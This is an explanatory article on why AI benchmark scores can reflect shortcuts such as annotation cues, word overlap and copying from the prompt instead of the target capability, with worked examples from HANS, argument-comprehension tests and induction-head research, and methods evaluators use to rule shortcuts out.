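# How AI models pass capability tests by shortcut, and how evaluators can rule it out

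## When does passing a test fail to show a capability?

Developers, governments and researchers judge what an AI model can do largely by giving it a set of tasks and counting the correct answers. They treat the score as a measure of some ability, such as mathematical reasoning or knowledge of virology. They are wrong to do so when the model reached the answers without using that ability, for instance through a clue in the wording or because the test was in its training data. Psychologists had the same problem testing people and animals long before language models existed, and much of the vocabulary for describing it comes from them.

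The standard example of passing a test without the capability is Clever Hans, a horse who seemed to do arithmetic, read and recognise musical notes, answering by tapping a hoof. His owner, the German schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten, believed in him, and a commission of thirteen found no trickery in 1904. In *Clever Hans* (1911), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to the questioner's posture. When Pfungst held up cards with numbers on them, Hans tapped the correct number in 98% of 42 trials if the questioner knew it, but in only 8% of 49 trials if nobody present did. When Pfungst fitted him with large blinders, Hans was right 89% of the time if he could still see the questioner and 6% of the time if he could not. People bent slightly forward after asking, to watch the hoof, and jerked their heads up very slightly when the count reached the answer. Hans started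 tapping at the first movement and stopped at the second.

The testers wanted to measure Hans's ability to do arithmetic and read numbers, which was the *target capability*. Hans watched the questioner instead, which was a *shortcut*. A shortcut is a way to get the right answer on a test without using the target capability, and it fails where that capability would succeed. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score reflects the ability that people take it to measure (in psychology, a "construct" is an abstract trait that nobody can observe directly). Hans's score of 98% had almost no construct validity as a measure of reading numbers.

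Pfungst also asked Hans to add 3 and 4, then stayed bent forward until the count reached 14. Hans tapped 14 times, although a horse that could add would have stopped at 7. Twenty-six trials of this kind had similar results. Such a question is a *diagnostic item*, a test item on which the shortcut and the target capability give different answers. A correct answer on an ordinary item is consistent with either explanation, and adding more ordinary items doesn't change that.

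Removing a cue completely can be hard. The first blinders that von Osten allowed were too small, and in 39 of 108 trials the observers could not decide whether Hans had seen the questioner. Hans answered correctly in 72% of those 39 trials. A Berlin newspaper reported that the horse answered correctly even with blinders on, and Pfungst thought the report was probably based on trials like these. A control that fails to remove the cue can do more harm than no control, because people then believe that the ability has been checked.

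*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many such cases in machine learning under one name. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on test data resembling the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In the paper's toy example, a network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars had always been at the top right or bottom left, and the network had learned these positions, so it did no better than guessing once the shapes moved. Another classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals partly by recognising the hospital, which it could do from a metal token on the scan, and relying on how common pneumonia was there. Its performance dropped at new hospitals.

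Geirhos and colleagues adapted a rule from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan, which says that a network should not be credited with a high-level ability if shortcut learning adequately explains the result. They add that networks can acquire such abilities. The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the ability is there, which is a sensible default in most of science. It seems less suitable when the ability is dangerous, because dismissing a real capability may do more harm than believing in an absent one.

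### What a shortcut does to a safety decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do serious harm or help someone do it. Developers or regulators use the results to decide on release or safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists areas for these evaluations, including cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, deception, AI research and unconstrained autonomy. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets a "High" threshold at capabilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and a "Critical" threshold at those that create a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) notes that Article 51 of the EU AI Act names benchmarks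 among the indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, and that developers of models in the higher class have more obligations.

A shortcut can cause a false alarm in such an evaluation. Suppose a model passes a test of laboratory troubleshooting because it can rule out the wrong options without knowing how to troubleshoot. The developer wrongly concludes that the model could guide a novice through the work, and delays or restricts the model.

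The other error is misreading a change in the score. Developers compare this year's model with last year's, or the same model before and after adding a safeguard, to see whether the capability changed. If the score changed because of the shortcut instead, they may keep a safeguard that does nothing or discard one that works. This error can leave people less safe, and it is harder to notice because a falling score on a test of a hazardous capability looks like good news.

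An evaluator needs some idea of how much of a given score comes from the shortcut. Discounting every high score would not solve the problem, because other faults push scores down, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* says that most AI risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case.

### How much of a score can a shortcut explain?

A simple formula gives a first estimate. Let *c* be the share of test items that a model solves by the target capability, and *s* the success rate of the shortcut on the rest. The observed accuracy *a* is then

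*a* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*s*

and solving for the capability gives *c* = (*a* − *s*)/(1 − *s*).

Suppose a model scores 60% on a test with four options per question. If it guesses blindly wherever it lacks the capability, its success rate on those questions, *s*, is 25%, and the share of questions it answers using the capability, *c*, is about 47%. If some cue raises *s* to 50%, the same score means *c* is only 20%.

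The formula also shows how a test score can mislead evaluators about a safeguard. Suppose *c* is 20% and *s* is 50%, so the model scores 60%, and the developer then trains it to lose its hazardous knowledge. If the training leaves the knowledge intact but makes the model worse at using the cue, so that *s* falls to 25%, the score drops to 40%. If the training removes all the knowledge but doesn't affect the model's use of the cue, the score drops only to 50%. The safeguard that removed no knowledge therefore lowers the score by twice as much as the one that removed all of it. Comparisons between models can mislead in the same way. A newer model with the same 20% capability and a shortcut that works 62.5% of the time would score 70%, a gain of ten points with no increase in capability.

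The formula requires *s*, the shortcut's success rate on the items that the capability does *not* solve, but an evaluator can't see which items those are. In practice, the evaluator measures the shortcut on the whole test, for example by hiding the question and letting the model choose from the options alone (a partial-input baseline, the score that remains when the part needed to answer is missing). Using that score as *s* assumes that the shortcut works equally well on easy and hard items.

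Shortcuts often don't work equally well on the items a model can solve and the items it can't. For example, a model might truly solve 40 of 100 items, while a cue gives away the answers to 30 of those 40 and 20 of the other 60. The shortcut then works on 50% of the test, and the model scores 40 + 20 = 60%. The formula returns *c* = 20%, half the true value. The estimate of *c* is too low whenever the shortcut works better on the easy items, and for a dangerous capability an underestimate is the worse error. If the shortcut works better on the hard items, the estimate is too high. A model might truly solve only 10 items, while the cue gives away none of those and 50 of the other 90. The score and the shortcut's success rate are still 60% and 50%, so the formula again returns 20%, but the true value is 10%.

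At the extreme, the model could have solved every item that the cue gives away without it, and *c* is the full 60%. A score of 60% with a shortcut rate of 50% is therefore compatible with any capability from 10% to 60%. Diagnostic items can narrow that range because they separate the two explanations item by item. But applying the formula means assuming that a model uses the capability wherever it has it, and a model that could solve a problem may still follow a misleading cue. Failure on a diagnostic item is therefore good evidence of what the model did on that occasion but weaker evidence of what it could do if pushed.

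### How often do benchmark makers argue for validity?

In educational testing, *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) calls this problem "construct-irrelevant easiness". It occurs when clues in a question or its format let some people answer correctly, or when the material is already familiar, as when a reader knows the passage in a comprehension test. The opposite problem is irrelevant difficulty, such as heavy reading demands in a test of subject knowledge. Messick also insists that validity is a property of the meaning people give a score, not of the test itself.

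Salaudeen and colleagues apply that principle to AI, asking which claim each evaluation should support. Their main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Accuracy on GPQA is decent evidence that a model can answer questions of that type. A claim about general reasoning ability goes much further, and the further a claim goes beyond the test, the more evidence it needs. That evidence must include what psychologists call discriminant validity, which means that the score does not simply track something else, such as memorisation.

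Salaudeen and colleagues draw on an alternative to construct-first testing from Lissitz and Samuelsen (2007). On this view, a test that reliably predicts the outcome of interest is valid for that use even if nobody can say what ability it measures. The view is reasonable for many practical purposes but less persuasive for dangerous capabilities, where evaluators hope never to observe the outcome and so have little to check the prediction against.

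Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, looked at what benchmark makers do in practice. They began with 46,114 papers, mostly recent and none later than 2024, from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, and automatic screening with a language model left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read these and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

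Of the 445 benchmarks in the review, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, though the reviewers considered about half of those definitions contested. Only 53.4% presented any evidence of construct validity, even though an argument that the tasks came from real work could count as evidence. About a third (35.2%) compared their results with those of similar benchmarks, 32.4% gave a human baseline, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, a plain-language account of the review, Bean, Hafner and colleagues write that the vast majority of the benchmarks fell short in at least one of five key areas.

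These percentages are approximate. For the 46 papers that two reviewers read, agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it does not establish how dangerous-capability evaluations compare. Its codebook has no question on whether benchmark makers tested how well a shortcut scores on its own. The 53.4% is best read as a generous upper figure for a much weaker standard than a safety decision needs.

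Combining scores from many benchmarks helps against errors that differ from test to test. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) uses statistical models to infer a few underlying capabilities from a large collection of scores. The standard technique from psychology worked poorly on language models because its dominant factor appeared to be a stand-in for their size. Kearns's own method treats size and measurement error separately, and it predicted results on unseen benchmarks better than the existing method based on size trends. But combining scores cannot remove an error that the tests share, such as when the options in twenty multiple-choice tests all give away the answer in the same way.

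Assessments of safety evidence have begun to apply stricter standards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists inaccurate measurement first among the main limitations of current testing, because many benchmarks do not accurately measure the capability they are meant to assess. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) recommends defining the construct in advance, looking for agreement between different instruments and inspecting failures item by item. The rubric in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) addresses shortcuts most directly. For a study's construct validity to count as "reasonable", its researchers should have ruled out, or at least addressed, explanations such as pattern matching, memorisation and compliance with instructions.

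Evaluators have to identify the shortcuts a language model might use before they can rule them out. In word matching, the model picks the sentence or option that shares the most words with the question. In copying, it repeats a string from earlier in the prompt. It can also recall what is usually associated with the names in a question, regardless of the document it was supposed to read. Cues in the answer options can let it answer without using the question. Contamination gives the model information about the answers by some route other than the target capability, typically through its training data. Answer lookup is contamination during the test, when an agent (a model that acts through tools such as a browser) finds the solution in its environment or online. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) observes that when a model recognises a benchmark and retrieves its answer key, the score partly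 measures skill at web research.

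## How did word overlap pass for understanding in language-inference tests?

Some of the most closely studied shortcuts in language models come from *natural language inference*, for years a standard test of whether a program understood English. The program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (the hypothesis must be true if the premise is), contradicts it, or leaves it open ("neutral"). One premise in SNLI, a large dataset from Stanford, is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". This premise entails "There are at least three people on a loading dock", contradicts "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks", and is neutral about "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family".

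Such problems seem to need grammar, counting and knowledge of the world. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) quotes one researcher's view that solving the task perfectly would take human-level understanding of language. SNLI has about 550,000 sentence pairs. Its successor, MultiNLI, has about 425,000, from sources that include fiction, letters and telephone speech. For both datasets, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

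### Answering without the premise

Inference ought to depend on both sentences, so a program that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than always guessing the most common label. Two groups tested this in 2018. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on just the words and word pairs in the hypotheses. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI correctly, against 34.3% for the most common label, and 53.9% of MultiNLI, against 35.4%. Also using only the hypotheses, Poliak and colleagues trained a neural network that got 69.0% on SNLI and beat the most-common-label baseline on six of the ten inference datasets they tried.

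Individual words predicted many of the labels. Poliak and colleagues found that in SNLI, all 52 uses of "Nobody" were in contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 uses of "sleeping". SNLI's premises are photo captions, and a worker can contradict a caption about people doing something by writing that they are asleep. "Cat" also signaled contradiction, probably because many of the photos showed dogs. Neutral hypotheses tended to add a reason or a detail ("because", "tall"), and entailed ones replaced a specific word with a general one ("animal", "instrument", "outdoors"). The workers may have picked up some of these habits from their instructions, where the sample answers included "animals outdoors" and a dog running "to catch a stick". The bamboo-stick hypotheses above contain three of the cues: "at least", a purpose clause, and "not".

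To see how far the cues inflated full models' scores, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test items into those their hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"). The best of three strong models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI the figures were 87.6% and 64.1%. They concluded that the field had overestimated its progress, which seems right. But a model that used only the classifier's cues would have scored zero on the hard items, so these models were also relying on something else.

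A high hypothesis-only score also doesn't prove that a model given both sentences relies on the cues. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) tested BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on MultiNLI items with the premises deleted. These are language models from 2018 and 2019, pretrained on a large body of text and then fine-tuned for a task. All three fell to about 35%, the score for always guessing the most common label, while an older type of network still got 45%. This is only weak evidence that the newer models ignored the cues, because an input with no premise is strange, and a model might use "not" as a clue only when there is a premise.

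Answering from the hypothesis alone is sometimes reasonable. One of the ten datasets has hypotheses about whether something was sentient, and a program can reject "The campaign was sentient" from general knowledge. The hypothesis-only network scored 86.6% on that dataset, compared with 80.6% for the best published model that read both sentences.

### HANS

Hiding the premise cannot reveal a shortcut that depends on comparing the premise with the hypothesis. The most obvious such shortcut is *lexical overlap*, which means answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted how often this rule works in MultiNLI's training data. When the rule applied, it gave the correct label in 2,158 cases and the wrong one in 261, an accuracy of 89%. About half of the exceptions had a negation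 in the premise that was missing from the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle those by adding a crude rule about negation while still ignoring word order.

McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) around three such rules. The table lists each rule with a pair of sentences where it fails and the accuracy of BERT after fine-tuning on MultiNLI. Each rule is a narrower version of the one above it.

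| Rule: answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is... | Premise | Hypothesis (not entailed) | BERT where the rule is right | BERT where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| made of words from the premise (lexical overlap) | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| an unbroken run of words from the premise (subsequence) | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
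| a complete grammatical unit of the premise (constituent) | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

The researchers generated the HANS sentences from templates. For example, the pattern "The [noun] by the [noun] [verb]" yields "The lawyer by the actor ran", which does not entail "The actor ran". Each of the three rules had five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and each template produced 1,000 pairs, for a total of 30,000. The researchers chose nouns and verbs that could plausibly go together in any combination. Otherwise a model could reject a hypothesis such as "The book read the student" as absurd without comparing it to the premise. For items that depended on how a particular verb behaves, they used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in the relevant constructions in MultiNLI's training data.

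BERT scored 84% on ordinary MultiNLI test items, but between 4% and 16% on the HANS items where the rules fail, where guessing would get 50%. A score so far below chance means that the model was consistently applying a wrong rule rather than guessing. A model that answered "entailment" to everything would produce the same pattern on HANS, but it could not get 84% on MultiNLI. BERT got every item wrong when the two sentences swapped subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Three older models scored between 1% and 11% on the items where the rules fail.

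Crowd workers also found HANS harder than MultiNLI. Ninety-five of them averaged 76% on HANS, while crowd workers in an earlier study had scored 92% on MultiNLI. The HANS average excludes another 105 workers who failed simple check questions. Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS. The three rules don't explain the crowd workers' mistakes, because the workers were about equally accurate whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%).

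### Balancing the cues

Evaluators can also expose a shortcut by changing the test so that the cue points to each answer equally often. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) does this for a test of argument comprehension. Each item has a claim, a reason, and two "warrants", which are assumptions that connect the reason to a conclusion. In one item, the claim is "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. The model has to pick the correct warrant, "Other search engines don't redirect to Google", over "All other search engines redirect to Google".

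BERT's best training run scored 77%, three points below the average for people with no training in the task. Niven and Kao were suspicious because BERT had no obvious source for the knowledge the items require. They found that the word "not" was a clue to the right answer. In 64% of items, "not" appeared in only one of the warrants, and picking that warrant was right 61% of the time. BERT reached 71% when they trained and tested it on the warrants without the claim or the reason.

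They then added a copy of every item with the claim negated. If the claim is "Google *is* a harmful monopoly", the other warrant becomes correct. Each warrant is therefore correct in one version and incorrect in the other, so its wording alone doesn't indicate whether it is correct. After training on the original items, BERT averaged 50% on this balanced test and never scored above 53%.

The formula from the previous section puts BERT's capability at about 21% on the original test, where its observed score was 77% and the shortcut rate was 71%. On the balanced test, where guessing gets 50%, the estimate is only about 7% even for BERT's best run. The estimates probably differ because BERT also used statistical links between the warrants and the rest of the item, which a warrants-only score cannot capture.

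Niven and Kao write that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That is a fair conclusion about these trained copies of BERT, but it doesn't show that BERT could not have learned to comprehend arguments, especially as the training set had only 1,210 items.

### Does failure show that a model lacks the ability?

McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT on MultiNLI plus 30,000 new sentence pairs, generated from the HANS templates but absent from the test. It then scored about 100% on every part of HANS. BERT might only have memorised the templates, so they ran further experiments that left some templates out of the training data. BERT's accuracy rose from 22% to 98% on one type it had not trained on, in which "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" does not entail "The lawyer saw the banker". But on the matching sentences with verbs like "remembered", where the inference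 does hold, its accuracy fell from 99% to 43%, so it seems to have at least partly replaced one crude rule with another.

A later experiment better distinguished whether BERT lacked grammatical information or failed to use it. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) reasoned that if BERT already encoded the grammar but had not learned to apply it to inference, a few examples of one construction should improve its performance on others. They swapped the subject and object in sentences from MultiNLI, so that "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". Adding 1,215 such pairs to the training data raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% on word-overlap items where the premise does not entail the hypothesis, while its MultiNLI score stayed at 84%.

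Accuracy also improved on constructions that the added pairs did not contain. On sentences like "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", it rose from 41% to 89%. Adding pairs with randomly shuffled words did not help, so the benefit came from the grammar in the examples. Passive sentences were an exception. BERT got only 13% of them right after the extra training, and Min and colleagues suggest that it may have lacked knowledge of the passive. For most of the other overlap constructions, BERT had the relevant grammar but wasn't using it. An evaluator who had seen only the 28% would have badly underestimated how well BERT could do after a little fine-tuning.

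Chance also had a large effect on the results. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI, but they ranged from 5% to 55% on the overlap items where the rule fails, and from 0% to 66% on subject–object swaps. Evaluators could not have detected these differences from the MultiNLI scores. The score of zero on swaps in the original HANS experiment came from one copy of BERT, and another might have got most of them right. All the copies did poorly on the subsequence items where the rule fails, with none getting more than 14% right.

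Much of the fault lay in the training data. MultiNLI had so few counterexamples to the overlap rule that a model could do very well whether it checked that the second sentence followed from the first or only that its words all appeared there. The repairs worked by supplying counterexamples. Training data can also push a larger model towards the shortcut. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model from Meta, on machine-written pairs selected to fit the overlap rule perfectly. Its accuracy dropped towards zero on the overlap items where the rule fails. They had expected ordinary machine-written data to strengthen the shortcut as well, but found no consistent effect.

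Different models learn different rules from the same data, so the data only partly explains why models rely on word overlap. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, a version of BERT with much more pretraining, on MultiNLI. BERT scored about 52% on HANS overall and RoBERTa 74%. When the training data fit two rules equally well, both pretraining and chance affect which one a model learns.

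### Finding shortcuts automatically

Researchers had to think of the three rules in HANS before they could test for them. Ravuru and Srivastava try to automate that step. They show a language model a sample of training items without the labels, and it proposes surface patterns that might serve as shortcuts. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for each item, for example "the two sentences share more than two words". The system then runs the code on the sample and keeps the patterns that predict a label. On MultiNLI, this process reduced 625 proposals to ten. These included three forms of word overlap, negation in the hypothesis, and an unusually long hypothesis, all of which resemble cues that researchers had already found by hand.

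The next step tests whether a particular model uses each pattern. One language model rewrites items to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label, and a different one checks the result. If the classifier's confidence in the associated label drops consistently, the system marks the classifier as relying on the pattern. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Removing word overlap lowered BERT's confidence in "entailment" by up to 15 percentage points. Removing negation lowered its confidence in "contradiction" by about 8 points, which suggests that BERT did use the hypothesis cues, although the missing-premise test had seemed to show that it didn't.

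The pattern with the strongest statistical link to a label was a word like "always" in the premise together with one like "never" in the hypothesis, but neither model met the system's criterion for relying on it. The cues found in a dataset are therefore only possible shortcuts, and an evaluator still has to test whether the model in question uses each one.

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the method on film reviews, where words such as "awful" predict the label because they express the opinion the model is meant to detect. It found no reliance on any of the patterns it tested there, a useful check that it doesn't label every predictive word a shortcut. When they used the MultiNLI patterns to retrain the models, the best retraining method raised BERT's HANS score by 12.6 points to about 65%, and RoBERTa's by about 4 points. Training on HANS-like sentences achieves far larger gains, but this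 approach didn't require knowing what HANS contains.

The method can find only patterns that fit into a line of code, so it would miss a shortcut based on topic or style. A rewrite may change more than the pattern. It may also remove several patterns at once, so the measured effect is an upper bound for any one of them. In a check of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept the correct label. The inference experiments covered only BERT and RoBERTa, which are small and old by current standards.

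### Larger language models

The HANS scores for larger models in this part date from 2024, and much stronger systems have since replaced those models, but the scores show how the shortcut changed as models grew. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, assembled a "shortcut suite" of six test sets, three from HANS, and prompted models with it, without fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI items and on the HANS items where each rule fails, with no worked examples in the prompt.

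| Model | MultiNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 80.0% |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2% | 97.7% | 48.6% | 47.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.7% | 83.8% | 58.3% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 54.3% | 42.2% | 6.0% | 0.8% |

GPT-4 scored about the same on MultiNLI as BERT had in 2019, but it no longer made the overlap mistake, though it still made some of the narrower mistakes. Asking a model to reason step by step often helped, but GPT-4's subsequence score fell to 61.3%. In one case, Gemini-Pro wrote out an analysis of "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" and concluded that it entails "The professor recommended the bankers", reasoning that the two sentences had the same structure.

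The suite's other tests are harder to interpret. In one, the researchers added an irrelevant true statement containing a negation, such as "and green is not red", to the end of each hypothesis. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%, which they attribute to a shortcut based on negation. But its accuracy also fell to 67.4% when they padded items with phrases like "and red is red", which contain no negation. Some of the first drop may therefore come from the strangeness of the text.

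Worked examples in the prompt had opposite effects in different studies. When Yuan and colleagues added three examples from MultiNLI, Llama 2 Chat 70B's accuracy fell from 40.7% to 3.6% on the overlap items where the rule fails. The smaller ChatGLM3-6B fell to zero, but it was probably answering "entailment" every time, since it was close to guessing even on ordinary MultiNLI items. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 3.1 and Mistral models did poorly on HANS without examples and much better with even one. They found almost no HANS text in the training data they examined, so contamination is unlikely to explain this result.

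The studies used different models, but the choice of prompt examples may also matter. Madaan and colleagues appear to have taken their examples from each benchmark's own data, so the HANS prompts could include cases where overlap misleads. Examples from MultiNLI would rarely include such cases. If the examples are the reason, a few lines in a prompt can affect which rule a large model follows, much as a few hundred training sentences did for BERT.

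## How do models copy from their prompt, and which tests can copying pass?

The word-overlap rule depends on comparing two sentences, but a language model working from a prompt can take a more direct shortcut and repeat something in the prompt. Copying helps models predict ordinary text because documents often repeat names and phrases. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, found that about 60% of the tokens in a popular training corpus had already appeared in the few thousand tokens before them. Models that learn to predict such text become good at copying, and can then pass tests whose answers are in the prompt.

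### The induction circuit

A *token* is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one. The model represents each token as a list of numbers and updates that list in each of a series of layers. *Attention heads* in each layer move information between positions. At each position, a head gives each token so far a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and brings in information from each token in proportion to its weight. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

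Suppose the text so far is A B C A B. The last time B appeared, C followed it, so a model that copies should predict C. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a circuit of two heads that does this:

1. In an earlier layer, a *previous-token head* marks each position with the token just before it. The position of C now carries the mark "preceded by B".
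2. In a later layer, an *induction head* at the final B compares the current token with these marks. The mark on C matches, so the head puts most of its attention there.
3. The induction head raises the probability of the token it attends to, which makes C the likely continuation.

The circuit needs two layers because a single head compares only two tokens and has no access to what came before either of them. It works for any A, B and C, including tokens that never appeared together in training.

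To find induction heads, researchers give the model a sequence of random tokens twice. Neither grammar nor memory can help to predict random tokens, so only copying can get the second half right. The *prefix-matching score* measures how much of its attention a head puts in the right place. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, use a simple version. For a sequence of *s* random tokens that then repeats up to its second-last token,

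score = (1/(*s* − 1)) × Σ *A*(*s* + *i*, *i* + 1), summed over *i* from 1 to *s* − 1

where *A*(*s* + *i*, *i* + 1) is the attention weight from the second appearance of token *i* to the token that followed its first appearance. In A B C A B, *s* is 3, and the score is the average of two weights: from the second A to the first B, and from the second B to C. If these weights are 0.9 and 0.7, the score is 0.8.

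The prefix-matching score measures only the second step of the circuit. Olsson and colleagues use a separate copying score to measure whether a head then raises the probability of the token. Şahin and colleagues found that, in an ordinary one-billion-parameter model, two of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores made the correct token less likely.

### What happened when researchers removed the heads

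Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads appeared abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. Over the same period, these models became much better at using context, measured by how much better they predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. That advantage rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 (a gain of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7). One-layer models made this jump only when the researchers changed the architecture so that a single head had access to the preceding token.

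Copying also made some predictions worse. The first paragraph of *Harry Potter* mentions "Mrs Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" first appears. After the induction heads formed, a model became worse at predicting "Potter" there, because it predicted "Dursley" again. That sentence happens to work as a test for copying.

The best evidence about what induction heads do comes from *ablation*, disabling part of a model and observing what it can no longer do. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations on models of up to six layers. In small models with only attention layers, induction heads provided almost all of the benefit from context. Small models that also had MLP layers, the other standard type, lost some of that benefit when their induction heads were disabled, but the researchers considered the results only suggestive that induction heads were the main source.

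They ran no ablations on their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, because of the cost, so their evidence for these models was mostly correlational. Induction heads appeared at the same time as the better use of context, but they acknowledge that some other mechanism might have formed then too. Crosbie and Shutova later tested larger models directly. Sabry and Belz (2025) report in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* that, in Crosbie and Shutova's tests, removing a small fraction of the high-scoring induction heads cut the benefit of worked examples by up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks.

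### Copying words and copying meanings

Copying one token at a time cannot explain how a model translates a word, since the translation may share no tokens with the original. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd et al., 2025) found a second set of heads, called *concept induction heads*, that copy whole words or names. For example, "windowpane" may consist of the tokens "window", "p" and "ane". When a model is about to copy the word, the token-level heads attend to "window", the next token to copy, while the concept induction heads attend to "ane", because models tend to store a word's meaning at its last token.

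To identify the two kinds of head, Feucht and colleagues ran a model on a prompt with a repeated sequence and recorded each head's output. They then inserted that output into a second run, where different random tokens had replaced the first copy of the sequence. Inserting the output of a token-level head made the next random token more likely. Inserting the output of a concept-level head made the *second* token of a multi-token name more likely, which suggests that the head was carrying the whole name.

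They then disabled each set of heads in Llama 2 7B and gave it lists of ten words to copy, translate or replace with synonyms or antonyms. Without the token-level heads, the model could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate. Disabling the concept-level heads made it worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. It could copy English words with either set disabled. Two other models behaved similarly, but the results of disabling token-level heads in Pythia-6.9B, an older open model, were less clear.

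Models without their top 32 token-level heads often paraphrased text they were supposed to copy exactly. Llama 3 8B, for instance, was meant to copy a short Python loop that picks out every second item of a list, but it wrote a one-line expression with the same purpose.

Given these results, a matched variant that changes only the wording may not rule out copying. If a passage mentions a "physician" and the evaluator changes the correct option to "doctor", the model can't copy the exact word, but a concept-level head may still connect the two. This is an inference from how the heads behave, which Feucht and colleagues did not test on a benchmark. An evaluator can avoid the problem by changing the facts in the passage so that a different option becomes correct, much as Niven and Kao did by negating the claims in their argument test.

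### Which tests contain their own answers?

Copying can help directly on an *extractive* task, where the answer is in the prompt. One example from Şahin and colleagues is the prompt "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:", which the model should continue with "pen". In an *abstractive* task, the answer is not in the prompt. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model has to supply "Cairo" from what it learned in training.

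A test's answers can appear in its prompts even if the test wasn't designed that way. LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage, and that word often appears earlier in the passage. Godey and Artzi added a component to their models that predicts the next token by pointing to an earlier one. In models with 1.7 billion parameters, LAMBADA scores rose by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, while the average gain over seven standard tests was less than one point. Easier copying is a likely reason for the difference, though the new models were also better at predicting tokens they did not copy.

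A model could often get the answer from either the prompt or memory. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026) gives the example "Granny Susie comes tomorrow. I love Granny ___". A model might write "Susie" because it found the name in the prompt, or because it saw "Granny Susie" in training. To rule out memory, Gonon and colleagues designed a task in which every prompt is a new sequence of random vectors. The final vector is correlated with just one of the earlier ones, and the model must output the vector that came right after that earlier one. In their experiments, the models that solved this task had formed the two-head circuit. An evaluator could apply the same idea to text by inventing a new name for each prompt. This would separate copying from recall but not from reading comprehension, since both would produce the same name.

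Even on an abstractive task, a model may be able to copy the answer from the worked examples. If a task has only a few possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative", the correct one has probably appeared in an example. Şahin and colleagues controlled for this by choosing examples whose answers all differed from the correct one. The average accuracy of their ordinary one-billion-parameter model fell from 20.6% to 15.1% on 34 abstractive tasks, and from 39.2% to 4.7% on three sentence-level tasks.

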